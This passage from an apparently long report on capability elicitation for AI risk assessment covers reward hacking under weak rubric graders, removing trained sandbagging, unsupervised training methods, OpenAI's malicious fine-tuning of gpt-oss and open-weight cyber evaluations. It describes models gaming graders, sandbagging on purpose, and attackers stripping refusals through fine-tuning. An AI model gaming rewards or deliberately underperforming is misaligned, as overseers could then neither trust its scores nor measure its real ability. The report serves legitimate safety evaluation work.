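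For a risk assessor, the most useful definition of capability is therefore what an attacker can get a model to do within a budget, provided that the budget specifies the number of attempts, their cost, the training available and how the attacker can recognise success. By this definition, the 20-step model is capable if the attacker can check and repeat each step, even though it would almost certainly fail a test of 1,000 complete attempts.

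## Training when no reliable checker exists

For many expert tasks, nobody can easily check the result, let alone each step. No automated test exists for a medical answer or a research plan, and the people available to grade it may have less relevant knowledge than the model. A trainer can instead reward answers that a fallible grader approves, or answers that the model gives consistently. Both approaches have recovered a good deal of ability in experiments, but both can also train a model to give wrong answers that score well.

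### How a weak grader goes wrong

Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 1% of 10,000 attempts, the grader passes 95 right answers and 990 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If the model is right half the time, only about 10% of the rewarded answers are wrong. A grader that is useful for training a model that often succeeds can therefore be useless for one that rarely does.

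Training against an unreliable grader can raise the grader's error rate, even though the grader hasn't changed. The wrong answers that pass usually share a feature, such as length or a confident tone, and RL makes the model produce more answers with that feature.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

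Noise varies randomly from one answer to the next, so the model can't learn to exploit it. Bias is consistent, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model grader was biased towards answers that included a claim to be correct, and could give them high scores. The grader also often gave full marks to every answer to a question, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from.

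A trainer can look for reward hacking by having a second, stronger model grade the same answers as the training grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and checks whether the two scores diverge. A second grader that is always too strict or too lenient doesn't invalidate this test, because a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. But if both graders miss the same flaws, their scores can rise together while the answers get worse.

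### Rubrics in medicine and science

In expert fields, trainers often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total is the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model graders pass criteria they should fail. It compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions.

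| Grader | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

These figures are shares of all judgements, including those on criteria the answers actually met, so graders missed a higher share of the failures. If the answers had failed half the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have missed about 40% of those failures.

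Mahmoud and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to pass and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly rewarded changes were probably not real improvements. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

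On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so a trainer who relied on it would have had no reason to stop training.

The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it, implied the required point without stating it, or mentioned the right topic but not the specific claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that a better grader reduces these errors without removing their cause.

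Even a perfectly applied rubric can reward worse answers. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, three stronger models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

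This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way an answer could be wrong. This also limits what the false-pass rates show about serious errors, because they count the criteria a grader got wrong and leave out any dangerous mistake that no criterion mentions. An evaluator without an expert is especially likely to write a rubric with such gaps.

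Other research found the same problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on clinical consultations and scored both how much relevant material their answers covered and how appropriate the answers were. Coverage rose by 5 points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half of the untrained model's score. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a grader from the same family as the training grader passed answers that a second model failed. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) also found that a total rubric score can rise while some aspects of quality steadily decline.

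The main weakness of this evidence is that the reference graders are models too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that theirs agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another, but they acknowledge that all the models might share some errors. They also ran each training setup only once.

One proposed warning sign doesn't need a stronger grader. The trainer puts the rubric in the model's prompt, collects the answers and measures how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger graders' scores peaked. A trainer could use this measure to decide when to stop, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself.

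### Weak demonstrations followed by RL

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging may have only a weak demonstrator and a weak grader. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), Ryd and colleagues tested whether these are enough to remove it. They trained gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, to sandbag on mathematics, science and coding problems. They then tried to restore its performance with weak and very weak supervisors, and with ten verified answers.

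SFT on weak demonstrations followed by RL was the only approach that worked reliably. SFT alone did not, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on a weaker model's answers often remain well below their full ability. RL alone usually led to reward hacking.

SFT comes before RL because each stage solves a problem that the other can't. A sandbagging model produces few good answers, so a weak grader mostly rewards bad ones, as in the example of the model that is right 1% of the time. As with a reliable checker, a short stage of SFT on mediocre answers raises the success rate, here until the grader rewards more good answers than bad ones. RL can then take the model beyond the demonstrator's level. If RL came first, the model would probably learn to exploit the grader, and SFT would then pull it towards the weak demonstrator's level, with no later stage to raise it further.

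Ten problems with verified answers are too few to measure a model's ability precisely. If a model gets five of them right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. But they can expose serious reward hacking. Suppose the grader passes 90% of a model's answers. If the model were really right that often, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer of the ten problems right.

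Like training on good demonstrations, the method works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may stop sandbagging only during training. This is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to rely on the model's work than for an evaluator who only wants to know what it can do, because good performance in training reveals the ability. But an evaluator who measures performance only after training could still be misled if the model recognises that the test is different from training.

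The model's sandbagging also came from deliberate training, so, like password locks, it may be too easy to undo.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A trainer with no grader can derive rewards from the model's own answers. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question from a model and treated the most common one as correct. It then rewarded the attempts that gave that answer and trained the model with GRPO. The model trained on the test questions but never saw the correct answers.

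Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, the method did almost as well as RL with the correct answers. But the votes may not have caused all of this gain, since random rewards also helped this model in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Random rewards did little for Llama models, so Llama-3.1-8B's improvement from 48.6% to 63.7% is better evidence that voting works.

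The method helped much less on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 30.8% to 34.1%. The gains on MATH-500 also shrank as the problems got harder. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model doesn't already know enough about the task. They also report failed runs caused by poor training settings.

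At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right because the model's wrong answers varied widely. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 50 give various other wrong answers. Rewarding the most common answer wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly withholds a reward from the 4, but correctly gives the other 50 nothing, so 78% of the rewards are right.

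This figure makes the rewards look better than they are. All 10 rewarded attempts are wrong, and GRPO gives each more than five times the weight of an unrewarded attempt, so training on that question pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The method presumably succeeds because the model learns something useful from the questions where the vote is right. It may work less well on multiple-choice questions because wrong answers are spread across fewer options.

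### What voting cannot correct

The limit is easiest to see on a question with two options. Suppose that a model casts 15 independent votes and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least 8 votes are, which has probability

Σ C(15, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 8 to 15

The majority of 15 independent votes is right about 79% of the time if each vote is right 60% of the time, but only about 21% of the time if each vote is right 40% of the time. With 101 votes, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to be the answer the model already favours, whether or not that answer is correct.

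Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions that the model answers correctly 60% of the time and 40% of the time, so its average accuracy starts at 50%. A trainer samples 15 answers to each question, takes a majority vote, and trains the model until it always gives the winning answer. The model is then completely consistent, but it is right on 79% of the first kind of question and 21% of the second, so its average accuracy is still 50%. If 80% of the questions were of the first kind, accuracy would rise from 56% to about 67%. With many more samples per question, it would approach 80%, the share of questions on which the model favours the right answer.

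Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. For a two-option question and *m* votes, the chance that the majority differs from the answer the model favours is at most

exp(−2*m*(*p* − ½)²)

With 300 votes and *p* at 60% or 40%, this is about 0.25%. More votes therefore quickly reduce the risk of an unlucky result, but they don't reduce the risk that the model favours the wrong answer. Without outside information, a trainer generally can't tell whether a clear majority is right.

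They also observed a severe failure in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems from 2025. Almost all the winning answers were wrong, and the model's agreement with itself rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. A trainer who could see only the agreement would have thought the training was going well.

The two-option calculation assumes that training on one question doesn't affect another, but real models can do better than it predicts. Zuo and colleagues trained a small model whose average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote, and Wang and colleagues also saw models solve problems that the models' first majority vote had got wrong. A model may learn a method on questions it usually gets right and apply it to others. The accuracy of the initial majority vote is therefore not a strict upper bound, but the training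 still depends on the model starting out right on enough of the questions.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in methods that reward a model's confidence instead of its agreement. All of these methods strengthened what the model already favoured, and performance consistently rose and then fell. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy, and less on changes to the training method. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse. The paper suggests using the number of steps before collapse to predict, with little compute, how much a model would gain from ordinary RL. This could help an evaluator decide whether a better checker is worth building.

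Evidence from outside the model can keep training from reinforcing a popular wrong answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such an answer gained votes from round to round when voting was the only signal, but checking answers with a tool could correct it. The tool acts as a kind of checker, so this approach only helps if it can test at least part of the answer.

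### Looking for labels that fit together

Majority voting considers each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a set of labels that fit together across many questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), applies to tasks in which a model labels statements as true or false. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

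score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label when it sees all the others, and α sets its weight. If the labels all reflect one idea that the model understands, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct, the model can easily predict each one from the rest. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as correct. This prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true.

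There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and has the model predict its label from the existing ones.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the result if the score improves. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

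The labelling method can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels. They used pre-trained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | Human or correct labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mathematical solution is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
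| Whether an answer repeats a common misconception | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rating each) | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

The last task comes closest to eliciting an ability that no available person has. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels could not have clearly shown what the model could do. ICM recovered almost all of the model's ability without any human labels.

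The labels were also more useful than their accuracy suggests. When the researchers randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, the model did worse with them than with ICM's labels. This seems to contradict Burns and colleagues, who found random errors less harmful than a weak teacher's systematic ones. ICM's errors probably do less harm because they come from the model's own understanding of the task, not a separate teacher's. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a related theoretical account, in which a pre-trained model has learned from a vast amount of text which claims tend to go together, and choosing labels it finds jointly probable uses that knowledge.

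ICM only labels answers, whereas most dangerous tasks require a model to write them. To train a model that writes answers, Wen and colleagues first used ICM with a pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a grader on these labels, then used the grader to train a chatbot with RL. On average, the chatbot matched one trained with a grader based on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another model graded the comparison, so the result is open to the same doubts as other model grading.

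Coherence can only bring out concepts that the model already has, so ICM fails when the trainer's criterion isn't already clear to the model. In one test, the researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. Nothing in the task revealed this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

### When the model finds the wrong pattern

A dataset can contain several coherent patterns, and the most obvious one may not match the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with methods that label statements without access to correct answers and methods that learn from much easier examples. They included a method that takes less compute than ICM and was about as accurate in earlier work, but they did not test ICM itself.

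In one experiment, adding a character to each mathematics problem who agreed with one of two proposed solutions, chosen at random, reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

Uneven data caused a second problem. A tester looking for malicious computer commands may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one (guessing would give 50%). A method trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

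The methods were also overconfident about questions with no objective answer. When the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, the methods gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics. An evaluator therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify questions that are beyond the model. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

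Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and some of their datasets were artificial. They also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. A sandbagging model might give false answers that are consistent with each other, and a search for coherence could then select them. ICM's results provide little evidence about this case because they come from pre-trained models that had not been trained to sandbag.

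These failures are hard to notice where the methods would be most useful, because evaluators there have no correct answers to compare the results with. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks don't rule out the failures, since those benchmarks often lack the misleading patterns and uneven data that made the methods fail.

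## Cybersecurity and biology: two domains with different checkers

Cybersecurity and biology are both standard subjects of dangerous-capability testing, but answers are easier to check in cybersecurity. Evaluators can usually tell at once whether an attack on a computer system has worked, as in Glazunov and Brand's exercises. In biology, a model can write a laboratory procedure that looks right, but the only real check is to carry it out, which can take weeks and would be irresponsible for the most dangerous procedures. Evaluators therefore rely on question sets with answer keys or rubrics.

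OpenAI tried training without experts in both domains in 2025 and saw larger gains in biology, for reasons that had little to do with checkers. The difference in checkers suggests that this training should work well in cybersecurity and badly in biology.

### What a small budget buys in cybersecurity

Because security exercises come with a checker, an attacker can use them to improve a model without knowing much about security. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model could be improved with eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. On 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, the success rate rose from 58% to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

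The baseline counts single attempts, and the gain was largest where the attacker could start again after a failure. Part of the gain probably comes from extra attempts rather than greater skill. An attacker can retry on a private copy of a program, but retrying is much harder on a live system, where failures can lock an account or alert a defender. The exercises were also easy. Even so, testing only the model as released would have missed an improvement that almost anyone could afford.

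### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI used a much larger budget on a stronger model before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of other open models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are of little use for judging risk once an attacker can retrain the model. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested the result, a procedure the paper calls malicious fine-tuning.

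OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong RL skills and infrastructure, the ability to collect data in the dangerous domain, and a seven-figure dollar compute budget. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker using its own most effective RL methods, so few real attackers are likely to be better at the training itself.

The team first used a further round of RL to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it with RL in each domain, giving it a web browser for biology and a browser and command line for cybersecurity.

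OpenAI interpreted the scores using a threshold in its own safety framework. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High too. It also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download.

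#### Results in biology

The biology training data combined public and internal question sets, browsing tasks and synthetic data. The team then compared the fine-tuned model with the others on four main tests.

| Test (August 2025) | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
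| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological risk, which a model grades with a rubric | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed, from procedures not available online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

On four more question sets from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so an attacker who did could probably get higher scores from them. That strengthens OpenAI's case that releasing gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, but it also means open models as a group posed more risk than the comparison shows.

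Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. On the long written answers, for example, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to respond, while the fine-tuned version scored above an expert baseline of roughly 20%. The training therefore mainly gave access to knowledge the model already had or could look up, and there is little evidence here that RL taught it much new biology.

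The model did worst relative to experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The team noticed this in early experiments and used o3 to help create synthetic training data for this skill, but the fine-tuned model still fell short of the expert baseline. The model may have been incapable of expert work, or the synthetic data may not have resembled the mistakes that matter in real laboratories. The team couldn't tell which because it had no comparable expert data to train on.

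Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They see this as an advantage for estimating an upper bound, since novices would be unlikely to train the model as well as OpenAI did. The estimate is less reassuring about specialist attackers, who might have better data than the team's, which the team describes as fairly small and incomplete.

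#### Filtered and unfiltered biology data

OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training text and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To test whether the cut made a difference, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general benchmarks and whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. It used the same training data to remove refusals from both models. The models then scored about the same in biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect.

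The comparison is a weak test of filtering in general. Halving a dataset may leave most of its facts in place, because the same fact often appears in many documents. The two models also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's result with studies in which filtering greatly reduced hazardous knowledge, and suggests that the details of the filter matter.

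Wallace and colleagues think the result may also mean that attackers could not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might help more than RL did. They did not test this, so their worst case does not cover an attacker with those documents and the means to train on them.

#### Results in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the team had a reliable checker and 264 training exercises, but the model barely improved. They trained it on high-school, university-level and unrated capture-the-flag exercises, and tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. Every model, including o3, failed all five unless the team gave it hints.

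Removing refusals and browsing, the two main sources of improvement in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused a security exercise, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and it found something helpful only 4% of the time.

The team also examined the model's failures and found that most of its problems were not specific to security. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools, made too little use of hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such general skills, so the team was not surprised that a few hundred security exercises added little. A checker that reports only whether the model found the hidden string gives the model no direct information about which of these problems caused a failure.

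The team also tried fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, a precursor to o3. These demonstrations didn't help, even when gpt-oss first reworded them in its own style. The password-locked models, by contrast, often recovered most of their ability from a single good demonstration. The most likely reason for the difference is that gpt-oss had no comparable hidden skill to recover, although the demonstrations came from easier exercises than the final test and may not have covered what it needed. Having the model choose the best of several possible next steps also made little difference. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

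Repeated attempts offered more. The team fitted the following curve to the model's results on professional exercises:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

This is the usual pass@k formula with an added exponent, α, which reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the exponent changes nothing. If α is lower, each extra attempt adds less because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *p* is 20%, seven independent attempts would be enough to raise the chance of at least one success above 75%, but with an α of 0.31 it would take about 360.

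The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75%. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker who privately searches public code for flaws, but a deterrent for one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

#### How far the study can be trusted

The evidence that gpt-oss's maximum capability is low is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because several kinds of training failed there even though the scoring was accurate. But the team used simple tools, and its training exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers had already improved results with systems that divide long tasks among several models. Since gpt-oss failed largely because it organised its work poorly, better tools might have helped it more than further training did.

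METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method but did not attempt to fully assess the model's capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Wallace and colleagues compare gpt-oss with models available in August 2025, so their conclusion depends on that date. They also warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each adds little.

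### Whether exam scores carry over to the laboratory

The biology results in OpenAI's study all come from exams. They are useful for estimating risk only if a model that does well on exams can also help someone in a laboratory. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this with novices using models from around mid-2025, and found very different amounts of benefit.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could use several leading models and the internet, while others had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The study used eight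 sets of tasks, including all four subjects that SecureBio had tested for OpenAI, so its results are directly relevant to scores on such tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

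The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered people, but it gives no sign that they helped.

#### What the trial could have detected

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they actually saw, doubling the odds would have raised completion to about 12%, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that. Tripling the odds would have raised completion to about 17%, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. The result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but not against a doubling of the odds.

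The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference was just short of conventional statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but excluding people who missed sessions makes this comparison less reliable. The group with models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people completed the step with models than without.

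Because data were limited, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Because the statistical model also draws on results from the other tasks, it estimates a benefit even for the three core tasks, where the raw count was slightly lower with AI models.

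#### Why the exams and the laboratory disagree

The two ratios, 4.16 and about 1.4, come from different people doing different tasks, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much exams exaggerate. But it is plausible that exams do exaggerate, because experts write the questions, and a well-written question already identifies the problem and the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. An expert's question can supply some of the ability the test is meant to measure, as the French dictionary does in the translation example.

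Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach handling techniques better than text does.

The models were also sometimes wrong. In one task, they often suggested incorrect materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than participants without them, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Someone without expertise can't easily recognise such a mistake, and it may not show up in the laboratory for days.

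The trial may also understate what the models could do with a better user. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, even though the work often depended on judging what something looked like. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. However, laboratory participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful, which suggests that more use alone would not close the gap.

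These results do not settle whether models with higher exam scores give more help in the laboratory, because participants could switch between models and the trial covered roughly one generation of them. Testing this would require similar trials with models whose exam scores differ widely. Scores have continued to rise since the study that found gpt-oss below experts. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures, troubleshooting, and answering open-ended questions, where their lead over the institute's expert baseline was up to 60%.

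Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real attacker would face obstacles the trial left out, but might also have newer models, more training or a skilled partner.

The trial also shows why nobody can use a laboratory as the checker in RL. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, about 22,600 hours in total, and completed the core tasks nine times. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration generated and scored 32,000 attempts in about three hours. Laboratory results can show whether an exam is misleading, but improving a model in biology still requires using the exam, or something like it, as the reward.

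### Open-weight models in 2026

The models in OpenAI's comparison are now well out of date. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short security tasks, and got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated networks.

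The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The institute also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with gpt-oss. The cause matters for forecasting because general improvements in planning could raise security scores without any training on security.

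Price affects what an attacker can do with these models. At advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than the other three models, and the extra runs would be worthwhile only if it had some chance of success and the attacker could tolerate repeated failures.

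Later in July, the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for the 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute had also used to test Mythos Preview. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

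In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five networks without hints. Kimi K3 has since completed a network, so OpenAI's finding that open models could not carry out such attacks no longer holds. The networks were different, so comparing the results doesn't measure the rate of progress. The network Kimi K3 completed had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems.

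Kimi K3 still clearly trailed the best models on harder technical work. On 41 tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot acknowledges Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

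These security results do not carry over to biology. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the leader of its work on AI and biotechnology, describes recent tests of several open-weight models. Their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. But information is only part of what an attacker needs, and RAND considers the risk of a complete attack very hard to test. Its results therefore cover only particular stages of an attack, and the same doubt about exams and laboratories applies to them.

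The 2026 security scores are not worst-case estimates like those OpenAI attempted. The AI Security Institute did not use special elicitation for the open models and expects its results to be slightly too low, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary and used few tests. The model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, includes a rating for chemical and biological risk, but such a rating can put an upper limit on what an attacker could do only if it also covers the model after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI's experience suggests that testing the fine-tuned model matters most in biology, where refusals alone had held one of the released model's scores near zero.

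## What an attacker cannot reach without the data

OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss in biology mainly gave access to knowledge that was already in the model's weights or on the internet. If a piece of knowledge is in neither place, further training may have nothing to bring out. Developers who remove hazardous material from a model's training data before publishing its weights rely on this argument:

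1. A dangerous result requires certain knowledge.
2. The model's weights lack this knowledge, or hold it only weakly.
3. The attacker can't supply it.
4. So no training within the attacker's reach will make the model produce the result.

The argument is strongest for facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as a random six-digit code. Scientific knowledge is rarely so isolated, and each step of the argument can fail.

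### Whether the knowledge is necessary

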